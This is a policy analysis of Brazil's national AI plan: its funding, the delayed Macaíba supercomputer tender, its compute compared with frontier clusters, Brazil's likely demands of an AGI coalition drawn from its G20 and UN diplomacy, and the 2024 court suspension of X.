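More than half of the plan's funding, about R$12.7 billion, is credit that companies must repay. The national science fund, FNDCT, supplies about R$5.6 billion more in grants. The annual federal budget accounts for R$2.90 billion, but MCTI's *Plano Brasileiro de IA* marks this as a projection that needs confirmation every year. Private companies would contribute roughly R$1.1 billion, state companies R$0.43 billion and other sources R$0.36 billion; the last two figures come from MCTI's *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*. Together, the FNDCT grants and the budget money give the federal government about R$8.5 billion, or 1.6 billion dollars, to spend without expecting repayment, and it has already assigned that money to domestic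 purposes. The plan would leave Brazil little money to buy equity in a coalition, or the votes that come with it.

It is unclear how much of the R$23 billion Brazil has spent. A working group of ministries and funding agencies must report on the plan's execution every year, but no total appears to be public. The science committee of the Senado Federal, the upper house of congress, included the government's capacity to carry out the plan in its own evaluation. The largest identifiable outlay is on cloud servers at Serpro and Dataprev, the federal government's computing companies. The government puts it at more than R$1 billion, according to Exame's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,3 bilhões para infraestrutura de IA e supercomputador* (2026), though some of this may not count as spending under the plan.

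### The supercomputer at Macaíba

On 20 August 2026 Lula visited the Augusto Severo science park in Macaíba, near Natal in the state of Rio Grande do Norte, to announce the plan's most expensive single machine. The press calls the machine PAX RN, after the park. The name is unrelated to Pax Silica. Thaisa Galvão's *Prefeitura de Natal renova parceria com Parque Tecnológico Augusto Severo* (2022) used it for the park almost four years before the American initiative began.

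The supercomputer's equipment would cost about R$960 million, plus R$100 million for preparation and operation, according to Tarde's *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão será instalado em cidade do Nordeste*. The money comes from Brazil's national science and technology fund (FNDCT), as Vilela reported in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2026). Companies, universities and government bodies would be able to use the machine.

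Progress has been slow. LNCC set up a committee on the technical requirements only in September 2025, fourteen months after the plan's launch (LNCC, 2025). FACC, the foundation buying the supercomputer for the laboratory, then postponed the deadline for bids from 8 October 2026 to 4 November. On 29 October it suspended the tender to consolidate the specifications, without setting a new date. Bidders will have 35 working days to respond once FACC republishes the specifications, so Queiroz's *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (2026) predicts that the choice of supplier will slip into 2027. The supplier could then take up to 520 days to deliver. In August the government forecast that the machine would be running by the end of 2027, but 2028 or 2029 now looks more likely.

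The delay followed changes to the rules. FACC had planned to give 70 per cent of the marks for technical quality and 30 per cent for price, but it cut the share for price to 10 per cent and gave the other 20 to production in Brazil (Queiroz, *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, 2026). Queiroz points out that a bidder can earn those marks by manufacturing servers in Brazil even if a foreign company designs and controls the AI chips inside them. The supplier must also lend Brazil some computing capacity before the machine arrives, but the documents do not clearly require that capacity to be in Brazil.

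Other conditions do more to protect Brazil's independence. FACC's technical specification, the *Termo de Referência* (2026), would disqualify any system whose trained models could not run on another supplier's equipment. It also requires technology transfer and the training of Brazilian staff. AGI appears in the software section, which calls for tools for everything from narrow AI to advanced AGI research. That section also has a category for "self-aware" AI, so it reads more like a borrowed classification than a research programme. The machine's stated purpose is to train and run language models for Brazilian users.

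### The rest of the programme

The August package also covered chips, a centre for evaluating AI, and a second computing centre, in Rio de Janeiro, with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. Together with the Macaíba machine, these items come to about R$2.5 billion.

The Brazilian Cloud would keep public data on servers in Brazil, managed by public companies. Esther Dweck, the minister for public management, said at the August event that foreign companies, most of them American, had historically stored most Brazilian data abroad. The new system would move that data to Brazil and let the state recover it in a legal dispute or seizure. Her ministry is still designing the system with Serpro and an industrial development agency, and they expected to finish the design by the end of 2026, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that relayed a report from the Brazilian site Brasil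 247. The government already has servers to build on, but when it announced the scheme it had not yet put a cost on the partnership with technology companies that would supply the cloud.

The government's own work on Portuguese-language models is at a similar stage. In August, officials spoke of international partnerships to build models in Portuguese and Spanish, and the Rio centre would do part of that work. Brazilian companies are already building their own, including Maritaca AI, from Campinas, which sells a family of Portuguese models called Sabiá.

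El Observador's *De la mano de China, Sudamérica construye una de las computadoras* reports that the government has set aside R$125 million, about 24 million dollars, for chip designs based on RISC-V, an open standard that anyone may use without paying for a licence. RISC-V would free Brazilian designers from foreign control over licensing, but they would still need a factory to make the chips, and the factories that can make the most advanced ones are mainly in Taiwan and South Korea. A project of this size could train engineers and produce specialized components, but it could not replace Nvidia's AI chips.

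The National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI has R$50 million and is partnered with the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG). It would study the risks and failures of AI models already on the market. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* lists the centre among the measures in the 2024 plan, so the government first proposed it two years before the August announcement.

One new computer, Soberano ("sovereign"), is running. UFMG opened it on 27 October 2026 to map Brazil from satellite and drone images. Its main AI server has eight Nvidia H200 chips, according to Estado de Minas' *UFMG lança supercomputador "Soberano" de IA para mapear território nacional* (2026). Soberano belongs to a university project, apparently not to the PBIA, and its AI chips have about a thousandth of the computing power planned for Macaíba.

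### How the planned machine compares with a frontier cluster

The Macaíba machine should reach 7,200 petaflops, or 7.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, in a 16-bit number format common in AI training, according to Exame's *Brasil juntou China e EUA para construir infraestrutura de IA* (2026). Exame considers Nvidia the most likely supplier. Reaching that speed would take about 3,200 of Nvidia's B200 chips, based on their published speed. Santos Dumont, the supercomputer that LNCC already runs, has about 20 petaflops, but that was probably measured in a more precise format, so the new machine would be less than 360 times as fast in a like-for-like comparison.

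Exame reports that the planned machine would draw about 4 megawatts. FACC set a limit of 3 megawatts for the processors, storage and network, and cooling may explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists xAI's Colossus 2 in the United States as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, more than 200 times as much. A single American company therefore has far more computing at one site than the Brazilian government plans to buy for the whole country. The aim of a top-five machine also looks out of reach, at least in the usual ranking of supercomputers. That ranking uses the more precise number format, and its leading systems mostly draw well over 10 megawatts.

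A rough calculation shows what Brazil could train. Large training runs typically achieve something like 40 per cent of a machine's theoretical speed. At that rate, the Macaíba machine would need about 80 days to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ calculations that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Better data and methods would probably make the resulting model more capable than GPT-4 was. To reach the draft treaty's threshold for frontier training, 10²⁷ calculations, it would need

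10²⁷ / (0.4 × 7.2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 11 years without serving any other user. Less precise number formats, one of which FACC lists as desirable, might cut this to about three years, which is still too slow to be practical.

Brazil's private sector does not make up the shortfall in computing power. Fabro Steibel, who directs the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, told an international meeting in June 2025 that Brazil had 1 per cent of the world's data centres and 0.2 per cent of its computing power (Digital Watch, *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, 2025). He was citing another organization's figures, and new data centres will have changed them, but Brazil's actual share of computing power would have to be many times higher to matter to a frontier project.

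### What a frontier project could use

Brazil's strongest material asset is its power supply. EPE, the government's energy research company, calculated that renewables supplied 88 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024, with hydropower the largest source. A data centre the size of Colossus 2 running all year would use about 1 per cent of what Brazil generates. By industry estimates, grid operators held back about a fifth of potential wind and solar output in 2025, much of it in the Northeast, because there was too little transmission capacity or demand to use it. Data centres near the wind farms could use some of this power, although they would need another source when the wind dropped.

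Foreign companies can already buy this power. TikTok, for example, announced in December 2025 that it would put a large data centre in the northeastern state of Ceará and run it on wind energy. A coalition could rent Brazilian capacity in the same way to run AI products for ordinary customers. Training its most advanced models there would be riskier, because whoever controlled the building might be able to steal the weights or shut the system down. Membership would therefore matter most for electricity, Brazil's most plentiful asset, but only founders would host the project's own data centres. Brazil could host one only if the founders changed that rule or needed its electricity badly enough to make an exception. The United States, Canada and Australia have large energy resources of their own, so Brazil's bargaining position would depend on how quickly those countries could connect new power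 stations to data centres.

**Minerals.** The US Geological Survey's 2025 summary lists 21 million tonnes of rare-earth reserves in Brazil, second to China's 44 million, but almost no production in 2024. Rare earths are used in the magnets of hard drives, cooling fans and wind turbines, so data centres need them, though in far smaller amounts than the car industry does. Brazil also mines about 90 per cent of the world's niobium, which is used mainly to strengthen steel. Neither gives Brazil the kind of leverage over AI that the Netherlands has through its chipmaking machines.

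Buyers can obtain the minerals through purchase contracts and investment. A US government lender has already agreed to finance Serra Verde, Brazil's main rare-earth mine, without any coalition. Processing is the difficult part, and China dominates it. Veja's *Lula defende IA brasileira para sair de disputa entre EUA e China* reports that Lula wants Brazil to do more of it at home, and that he said in September that foreign companies were welcome but would have to work under Brazilian command and share their knowledge. A coalition that wanted refined Brazilian rare earths might therefore have to help build the refineries. That would be a reason for a long-term industrial agreement, but not for giving Brazil votes on how to train AI.

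**Researchers.** Brazil has good universities and a respected mathematics institute, IMPA, but its research workforce is small for its population. UNESCO counted just under 900 researchers per million inhabitants in 2014, about a fifth of the American figure. That number is old and covers every field, so it is a poor guide to how many Brazilians could work on frontier AI. The government plans to increase the supply, and the terms of the Macaíba purchase include training 5,000 people over five years.

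A coalition could hire Brazilian researchers individually, as American companies do now. Membership would mainly make security clearances easier, since a project that guards its secrets may be reluctant to employ citizens of countries with no agreement on protecting them. The Brazilian government might also object to losing these researchers. *Lula defende soberania digital e diz que Brasil está pronto* (Abrão, 2026) reports that Lula compared young specialists who go abroad to footballers whom European clubs buy too early, and said he wanted them to keep playing for Brazilian teams. A coalition laboratory in Brazil would suit him better than recruiting Brazilians to work abroad, but it would be harder to keep secure.

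**Portuguese-language data.** About 2 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many AI developers use, are in Portuguese, and developers can download them without asking Brazil. Making a model good at Portuguese does not take much computing either. In *Sabiá: Portuguese Large Language Models* (2023), Ramon Pires and colleagues took models trained mostly on English and trained them further on Portuguese text, using 3 per cent or less of the computing used in their original training. The models then did clearly better on a set of 14 Portuguese tests. A small team did this in 2023, so a frontier project would not need Brazil as a member to do it.

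Government records are more valuable because nobody can collect them from the web. The public health service covers a population of more than 200 million, and its records could be useful for medical AI. A coalition would need Brazil's permission to use them on terms that satisfy Brazilian privacy law, but a research contract could provide that. The data is also not ready. Lula complained in August that ministries treat their data as private property to keep power, and he wants Serpro and Dataprev to bring it together.

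An AGI project would need outside evaluators to test whether its models are dangerous and whether they work properly in other languages and countries. Brazilian evaluators could look for failures that English-speaking teams would miss, such as safeguards that work in English but not in Portuguese. They might also be more credible to other Latin Americans than the project's own staff.

Brazil has little capacity for this at present. The R$50 million for the transparency centre is about $10 million, roughly a tenth of what Britain's AI Security Institute spends in a year. The coalition could commission Portuguese-language tests of a finished model from Brazil by contract, without making it a member. Testing models before release, or checking whether developers had kept to their own rules, would require access that a contractor could lose by reporting bad news but that membership could make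 a right. This gap in capacity would also be the cheapest for Brazil to close before negotiations began, because the sums involved are small by the standards of AI.

The founders could therefore buy what they want from most of these resources. The exceptions are hosting and independent evaluation, which depend on treaty rights that MacAskill's design does not currently give a member like Brazil.

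### Whether a Brazilian AI is compatible with the training ban

Lula described his ambitions for AI differently in August and September 2026. On 11 August he told a meeting on digital sovereignty that Brazil was ready for AI, but not to compete with China or the United States. The government wanted to concentrate on fields such as agriculture, health and energy, where it believed Brazil already led and had unique data. On 25 September he told a business audience in São Paulo that Brazil was capable of competing with both countries. He said he did not want to argue over whether to use Chinese or American AI, but wanted "one of our own."

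The September speech came nine days before the first round of the presidential election, so it may have been partly campaign rhetoric. But Lula won the second round on 25 October and will be in charge of the plan for another term. Exame's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that he had about 52 per cent of the valid votes in a nearly complete count.

The August version is compatible with a coalition that bans frontier training outside it. Brazil could train Portuguese models, adapt open ones and build systems for its hospitals and farms without coming near the frontier threshold. The September version is incompatible if "one of our own" means a rival to the best American and Chinese models, because Brazil would need the project's approval to train it. But the PBIA does not fund such a rival. Its entire infrastructure budget is about 1.1 billion dollars, while a data centre on the scale of Colossus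 2 costs tens of billions.

That could change in two ways. The project might lower the threshold as better methods allowed developers to build dangerous systems with less computing, which could bring the Macaíba machine within the ban. The treaty would also have to settle whether the original developer's computing counts towards the limit when Brazil adapts a very large model that someone else has trained. If it did, even modest Brazilian projects might need permission.

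The plan's dependence on American hardware gives Brazil a stronger reason to join the coalition than the training ban gives it to stay out. Countries outside the coalition might not be able to buy frontier chips, so Brazil could be unable to replace or expand the Macaíba machine with current Nvidia hardware. Its RISC-V project could not fill the gap. Huawei chips might, but relying on them would only shift to China the dependence that Lula wants to escape.

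The Brazilian Cloud would be harder to reconcile with membership. It is meant to keep public data on servers run by Brazilian public companies. If Brazil had no share of the model weights, ministries would have to send their data to the project's data centres abroad to use the coalition's best models. Brazil could keep sensitive records on its own weaker models and use the coalition's for everything else. It could also ask the project to install sealed hardware in Brazil that ran the models without revealing the weights. FACC already requires the Macaíba machine to support a form of this, in which the processor cryptographically protects data and models while they are in use. The founders would still have to trust that protection to hold against a state that physically possessed the hardware.

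## What Brazil asked for in its G20 presidency and since

A negotiation with Brazil would cover more than where Brazilian data is kept. Brazil does not appear to have published any terms for joining an AGI coalition, so the best guide to its likely demands is what it has asked of other governments on AI since December 2023, when it took over the one-year presidency of the G20. The G20 is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and both the United States and China are members.

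### From Brazil's proposal to the agreed texts

Brazil opened with its own paper, the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Issue Note*, in which it complained that international debates on AI overlooked the concentration of capacities, datasets and infrastructure among a small group of actors. It asked members to discuss how to reduce inequality between countries in AI capabilities, including computing, and whether open-source models could widen access. It also promised a report on the capabilities countries would need to benefit from AI and "ensure their sovereignty".

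The members answered in two texts, both of which needed every member's consent. Digital ministers agreed the G20 Maceió Ministerial Declaration (2024) in September, and heads of government agreed the G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration (2024) in November. Three days before the ministers met, four groups that advise the G20 from outside government made their own requests in the *São Luís Declaration* (2024). These groups represent civil society (C20), labour unions (L20), think tanks (T20) and women's groups (W20). The table shows what each text contains on AI.

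| Subject | Ministers, Maceió | Leaders, Rio de Janeiro | Advisory groups, São Luís |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality | Narrow the gaps in AI capacity within and between countries; use data from varied languages and cultures | Share AI's benefits equitably; halve the digital gender gap by 2030 | Recognize unequal power between countries; correct racial and gender bias; reform intellectual property |
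| Work | Nothing on working conditions; training in new skills | Consult workers when bringing in AI; guidelines from labour ministers | Collective bargaining; shorter hours without lower pay; fair pay for people who label data |
| Computing | Help all countries, especially developing ones, to use data and computing | No specific promise | Expand electricity, connections and computing power |
| Capacity building | Joint research, shared knowledge and voluntary technology transfer | Inclusive cooperation to help developing countries | Invest in AI education; use development aid to pay for developing countries' participation |
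| United Nations | Acknowledge two General Assembly resolutions and await a report from UN advisers | A role "alongside other existing fora" | A UN-backed scientific panel with its seat in the Global South |

None of this is legally binding. In the Rio declaration, the leaders call the G20 an informal group and say they want it to remain one. They also welcome their labour ministers' decision to write guidelines on AI at work, which is about the most concrete step in the AI passages. The São Luís requests have even less force, since no government signed them. In Maceió, the ministers only took note of the advisory groups' contributions.

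Brazil's most pointed language was dropped during the negotiations. Ministers wrote about disparities and digital divides but left out the complaint that a few actors control the technology. The AI passages of both declarations also omit the word "sovereignty". Brazil had used it in its note, and the Brazilian chair's summary of an April 2024 G20 seminar has a heading on digital sovereignty in AI. An annex to the Maceió text contains a milder version, about improving countries' capacity to determine their own digital and AI future. G20 ministers welcomed the annex, but it presents this as a recommendation by the Brazilian presidency, not by the members.

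G20 members accepted that developing countries should take part in developing AI as well as using it. The United States was among those that adopted the declaration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Maceió Ministerial Declaration on Digital Inclusion* (2024). But any technology transfer has to be voluntary and "on mutually agreed terms", so a government that refuses to share anything still complies.

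The Biden administration's consent in 2024 is also a poor guide to what Washington would accept now. Under Donald Trump, the United States boycotted the November 2025 summit in South Africa, whose G20 presidency was meant to continue the work on AI.

Representation was a wider theme of Brazil's presidency. Lula made the reform of global institutions one of his three priorities, and the leaders agreed in principle to enlarge the UN Security Council to benefit under-represented regions, including Latin America. They also called for developing countries to have more say in international financial institutions. But the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 174 commitments from the summit, and only 10 per cent were on institutional reform, fewer than on climate and development.

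### What the São Luís groups add

The texts the Brazilian government negotiated are better evidence of what it wants than the São Luís declaration, which is more useful as evidence of what unions, researchers and activists would expect from any agreement on AI. Some of their requests would be difficult for an AGI coalition to meet.

The groups argue that technology companies use trade secrets to withhold data, which stifles innovation and makes AI systems impossible to explain. They want intellectual property reform, outside audits, access to data for qualified researchers and public reports on what advanced models can and cannot do. A coalition could publish test results and admit auditors, but its security would depend on keeping model weights and some research secret.

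The groups write that countries need to comply with safety standards to have access to AI's benefits. MacAskill proposes a similar exchange with non-members in good standing. The groups do not say who should set the standards, and they were not writing about a ban on frontier training. Still, the passage suggests that Brazilian critics might object more to a coalition writing the rules than to conditional access.

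### The UN panel and dialogue

Brazil has also pursued its agenda through the UN. A Brazilian official, Estela Aranha, sat on the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which in September 2024 recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The São Luís groups had asked for such a panel, modelled on the one that assesses climate science. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

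The panel's 40 experts assess evidence and serve as individuals, so a Brazilian member would not represent the Brazilian government. Every UN member can take part in the dialogue, which the General Assembly planned to hold in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments gave neither the panel nor the dialogue any power to regulate developers, so Brazil has obtained a universal forum for discussing AI but not the binding authority that a training limit would need.

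The United States opposed even this modest arrangement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to exert centralized control over AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel's experts. The United States, the coalition's most powerful founder, would resist a Brazilian request to connect the coalition to the UN.

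### New Delhi, February 2026

Lula took his case to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination," he warned, according to a headline on the presidential website (Planalto, *Mission to India*, 2026). He also complained that a handful of conglomerates were appropriating data from Brazil's citizens, companies and public bodies without returning equivalent value or income (Dias, *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, 2026).

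Lula's remarks about existing groups are more relevant to a coalition. ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reports that he mentioned both China's plan for an international AI organization and the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7 group of rich democracies. He said neither could replace the universality of the UN. Brazil had accepted a text in 2024 that put the UN alongside other forums, but by 2026 Lula was asking for the UN to be the central one, as BRICS leaders had in a 2025 statement in Rio.

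The summit did not give him that. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organizations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which India announced on 21 February. The Embassy of India in Belgrade posted a list of endorsers that includes Brazil, China and the United States. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes that the principles are voluntary. The text refers to respect for national sovereignty, but Dias points out that it does not explicitly mention the UN or multilateralism.

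The signatories instead called for "multistakeholder engagement". In a multistakeholder body, companies and other private organizations share in the governance that a multilateral body leaves to governments. Brazil's recommendations as G20 president included multistakeholder partnerships, so it does not object to involving companies as such. Lula objected to governance without the UN at its centre.

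MacAskill's design gives votes only to countries, so it is closer to Lula's position on this point than the New Delhi text is. A Brazilian government could therefore present the coalition as a way to put states in charge of large technology companies, but it would also have to defend the American majority.

In *AI*, an opinion piece for CircleID, the Brazilian public-policy specialist James Görgen writes that Lula was reluctant to endorse the declaration because it did not refer to multilateralism or the UN, and that Brazil endorsed it at the last minute. Görgen names no source, and Dias repeats the claim on his authority, so the two accounts are not independent. The claim fits Lula's speech, but it does not establish how close Brazil came to refusing.

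Görgen also criticizes the declaration for omitting technology transfer and failing to mention developing countries. He thinks only binding obligations can remedy technological dependence, and that the declaration's voluntary schemes will change little. If he is right, Brazil should prefer a treaty to another declaration, which is a reason to take a coalition's offer seriously.

India, the host, showed how little support Brazil could count on by joining Pax Silica the day after Lula spoke. Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had spent the previous year on an industrial policy for minerals, chips and data centres that closely matched American wishes. Lula still reached agreements with India on minerals and digital technology, but he had less success changing a text that dozens of other governments had to accept.

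### Four likely demands

Judging by this record, Brazil would probably bring four demands to talks on an AGI coalition. The table compares them with MacAskill's design and marks the ones that benefits alone could meet.

| Likely demand | Closest offer in the design | Benefits or votes? |
|---|---|---|
| A voice in decisions | Votes for any country that buys equity | Needs votes, and a seat on the governing board |
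| Shared benefits | Profits and paid access to models, even for outsiders in good standing | Benefits alone, if Brazil can rely on them |
| Technology transfer | Members' right to buy frontier chips | Benefits alone for skills and hardware; model weights need founder status |
| A link to the UN | No UN vote or veto | Neither; the founders would have to write it into the treaty |

**Shared benefits** would be the easiest demand to meet. Brazil has asked for an equitable share in general terms and has never named a figure, which leaves room to negotiate. However, the coalition could withdraw the benefits by ruling that Brazil was no longer in good standing, and Brazil would have no vote on that ruling if it had stayed outside. A fixed formula for sharing profits and an independent arbitrator would reduce that risk without giving Brazil a vote.

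**A voice in decisions** would cost more. If investors put 200 billion dollars into the project (an invented figure), Brazil would have to invest more than 1 per cent, or 2 billion dollars, to get a seat on the governing board. That sum is more than all the grants and budget money in its national AI plan. Brazil would have the most influence on major decisions, where it might help other members block a supermajority.

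In the Rio declaration, G20 leaders welcomed a 25th seat on the executive board of the International Monetary Fund, created to give Sub-Saharan Africa a greater voice. The seat is a precedent for separating representation from money, and the coalition's founders could likewise reserve a board seat for Latin America regardless of how much the region invested. This would fit what Brazil has asked for in other institutions, although Argentina and Mexico might not want Brazil to fill the seat.

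**Technology transfer** covers several things that differ greatly in risk. The coalition could train Brazilian engineers, pay for joint research and help adapt models to Portuguese without revealing much. Selling Brazil frontier chips would be riskier, but the design already allows such sales to members. The design reserves model weights for founders. The G20 wording Brazil agreed to would not help it obtain them, because that wording says transfers should be voluntary. Brazil would need to show that it wanted the skills and equipment more than the weights.

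**A link to the UN** could be weak or strong. With a weak link, the coalition would report regularly to the UN's scientific panel, answer questions at the dialogue and let non-members submit complaints. The founders would give up little control, though Washington might still object on principle. With a strong link, a UN body would approve the coalition's rules or be able to overturn them, which would bring back the risk of deadlock that MacAskill wants to avoid.

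Brazil might also raise workers' rights, because the Rio declaration covers them and Brazilian unions care about them. But it could protect workers through its own laws, and the draft treaty's training limit would not prevent that.

### Bargaining position or principle

Brazil may be criticizing the powerful to get better terms from them. If so, it would join a coalition if the chips, investment and status were good enough. Brazil accepted weaker wording in 2024 and endorsed the New Delhi text without its main demand. After his speech against concentrated power, Lula met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and promoted his government's plan to attract data centres. Dias reports that they promised to deepen their partnership, and that Brazil had already spent more than 200 million dollars of public money on Google products in about three and a half years.

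Brazil also has a reason to settle. Görgen warns that countries outside Pax Silica will miss the help that American diplomats give partners in obtaining advanced chips. But he does not consider Brazil's absence a clear disadvantage in the short term, because membership brings obligations on exports and security that would force the country into delicate choices.

Brazil gave up very little in either case, which weakens this reading. Endorsing a voluntary declaration that lacks a favourite phrase is a much smaller concession than signing a treaty that restricts training and trade, so Brazil's flexibility in New Delhi is weak evidence of how it would treat a real coalition.

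Alternatively, Brazil may hold a principle that excludes a closed club. Its constitution lists equality among states as a principle of its foreign policy. In *Discurso do presidente Lula na abertura do Debate Geral* (2025), Lula told the UN General Assembly that attacks on sovereignty, arbitrary sanctions and unilateral interventions were becoming the rule. He could see a coalition that cut off AI trade with countries outside its rules, without a UN mandate, as another example. He applied his argument about universality to China's organization as well as to a Western one, which suggests he is motivated by more than hostility to Washington.

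Brazil joined the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, under Lula's predecessor Jair Bolsonaro. In New Delhi, Lula complained that such a group could not replace the UN, but he did not say that Brazil should avoid it. This suggests that Brazil can belong to a limited group as long as the group does not claim to govern everyone else. An AGI coalition would come much closer to making that claim, because it would penalize countries that trained frontier models without its approval. Opening membership to all countries would answer the objection that the coalition was closed, but a small group would still have written the rules.

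The narrower principle fits the record best. It implies that Lula's government would accept an agreement to buy access or supply resources more readily than full membership, and that a credible UN link could make membership easier to defend. This judgement is based on speeches and non-binding texts, mostly from under one president.

The founders could test whether Brazil's support for a UN role is a matter of principle or a bargaining position by offering it a choice of two packages. One would contain more chips and a larger share of profits, with no role for the UN. The other would be less generous but would include reporting to the UN panel and a place for non-members in the talks on the permanent treaty. If Brazil chose the first package, that would be evidence that it was bargaining. If it gave up chips and money for the UN link, that would be much better evidence of principle than anything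 it has signed so far.

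## The 2024 suspension of X and authority over foreign technology

Brazil's supreme court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), blocked the social network X, formerly Twitter, throughout the country from 30 August to 8 October 2024, during Brazil's G20 presidency. It did so to enforce national law after X refused to obey its orders to block accounts and closed its Brazilian office. A foreign coalition that sold access to AI in Brazil would also be subject to Brazilian courts unless a treaty exempted it.

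### How the ban came about

Justice Alexandre de Moraes was leading an investigation into "digital militias", which investigators suspected of spreading fake news and hate speech under former president Jair Bolsonaro, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). A related police inquiry began in March 2024, after two profiles announced that Allan dos Santos, a pro-Bolsonaro blogger, would expose the federal police officers working on the court's cases. The police suspected obstruction of justice and incitement to crime, according to a Supremo Tribunal Federal decision that X has published in English.

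In April, X's owner, Elon Musk, declared that the platform would stop obeying the orders to block accounts. In his written vote explaining the ban, Moraes (2024) calls this a campaign to incite disobedience, and he put Musk under investigation. Congresso em Foco's *Rede social X foi suspensa pelo ministro Alexandre de Moraes* reports that in August X failed to suspend the profiles of a sitting senator, Marcos do Val, and others under investigation.

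X announced on 17 August that it was closing its Brazilian office. It said Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension*. Moraes took the announcement as an admission that X intended to keep defying the courts. He froze its bank accounts the next day, and on 28 August he gave it 24 hours to appoint a new representative or face suspension. The court delivered this notice by posting it on X, a method the Rio Grande do Sul state bar association (OAB/RS) called unprecedented in Brazil.

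X's unpaid fines had passed $3 million. To collect them, Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet provider owned by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

X let the deadline pass, and on 30 August Moraes suspended it until it obeyed all the orders, paid the fines and named a representative. He ordered the head of the telecoms regulator to put the block into effect immediately and report to the court within 24 hours. He also set a fine of R$50,000 (about $8,900) a day for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that can make a user appear to be in another country. He ordered Apple and Google to remove several VPN apps from their stores, but suspended that order the same day to spare other companies unnecessary disruption.

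On 2 September a panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously confirmed the ban. Luiz Fux voted with the reservation that the VPN fine should not fall indiscriminately on people and companies that had taken no part in the case, according to Brasil de Fato. The panel did not discuss Starlink's accounts. Starlink had appealed, arguing that it was not part of the X case, but Cristiano Zanin, another panel member, rejected the appeal, according to Fortune (2024).

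The court then collected R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts. About 60 per cent of it, R$11.07 million, came from Starlink's accounts and the rest from X's. Moraes unfroze the accounts once the banks had transferred the money.

X reappeared in Brazil in mid-September after it began routing traffic through the servers of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. X said its return was an accidental result of changing servers. Moraes ordered it to stop or pay R$5 million a day (Almeida, 2024, *Top court justice orders X to end new blockade circumvention*). X reappointed its former representative on 20 September and told the court on 26 September that it had fully complied.

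The next day Moraes added conditions, according to ABC News' *Brazil judge makes new requests to allow X to be reinstated*. X had to pay a R$10 million fine for returning to service in September, its representative had to pay a R$300,000 fine, and Starlink had to withdraw its appeals. X deposited R$28.6 million, but JURIST's *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account* (2024) reports that the money went to the wrong account, which delayed reinstatement again. The deposit matches the sum of the two new fines and the original R$18.35 million, and it is unclear how the court treated the money it had already taken. Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October.

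### The legal basis

The ban depended mainly on the duty of foreign companies to keep a legal representative in Brazil. Under the Civil Code, a foreign company must prove that it has appointed one before it can operate there (article 1,134). The company answers to Brazilian courts for what it does in the country (article 1,137), and its representative must have the power to settle any matter and receive court papers (article 1,138). Without a representative, anyone suing the company would have to send the papers through foreign courts, which can take so long that the claim fails. X operated through a Brazilian subsidiary, and Moraes reasoned that the foreign owner could lawfully offer the service only as long as that subsidiary existed and had someone to answer for it.

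Moraes based the sanction on article 12 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, which provides for warnings, fines, temporary suspension and a ban on activities. In his opinion supporting the order, Zanin (2024) drew on article 139 of the Civil Procedure Code, which allows judges to take the measures needed to enforce their rulings.

The STF had enforced the same duty in 2022, when it suspended the messaging service Telegram for having no representative and restored it after Telegram appointed one, according to Congresso em Foco's *1ª Turma do STF decide nesta segunda se mantém ou derruba suspensão*. X therefore had good reason to expect suspension if it closed its office.

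### Enforcement or overreach

Defenders of the ban emphasize that X could have appealed without disobeying. The prosecutor-general, Paulo Gonet, argued this in the opinion that Moraes quotes, and cited a press report that Musk had complied with hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey without complaint. If that report is right, Musk was not applying a general rule against removing political content. Flávio Dino, a justice on the panel, said that a large bank account does not confer immunity from the law, according to Axios' *Brazilian Supreme Court panel upholds X ban* (2024). The Conselho de Comunicação Social, which advises Congress on the media, called X's closure of its office an abusive attempt to escape the law and defended the suspension as a response to an affront to Brazil's sovereignty.

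Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre decisão do STF sobre VPNs* (2024) calls the suspension proportionate because X had repeatedly disobeyed the court, but considers the VPN fine disproportionate. Laboissière's *OAB pedirá ao STF revisão de multa* (2024) reports that the national bar association objected that nobody should be fined without first having a chance to defend themselves.

Other Brazilians reject the ban itself. *Ecossistema digital e os efeitos epistemológicos da suspensão do X* (2026) argues that the STF had made itself investigator, victim and judge, because it was investigating attacks on itself and blocking profiles without a request from prosecutors. It also reports that many lawyers think the court stretched article 12. The wording gives them some support, since article 12 punishes breaches of two other articles, which cover protecting users' data and applying Brazilian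 law to that data, and does not mention refusing to remove accounts. Moraes relied on one of those two, article 11, to argue that internet companies active in Brazil must obey Brazilian law in general.

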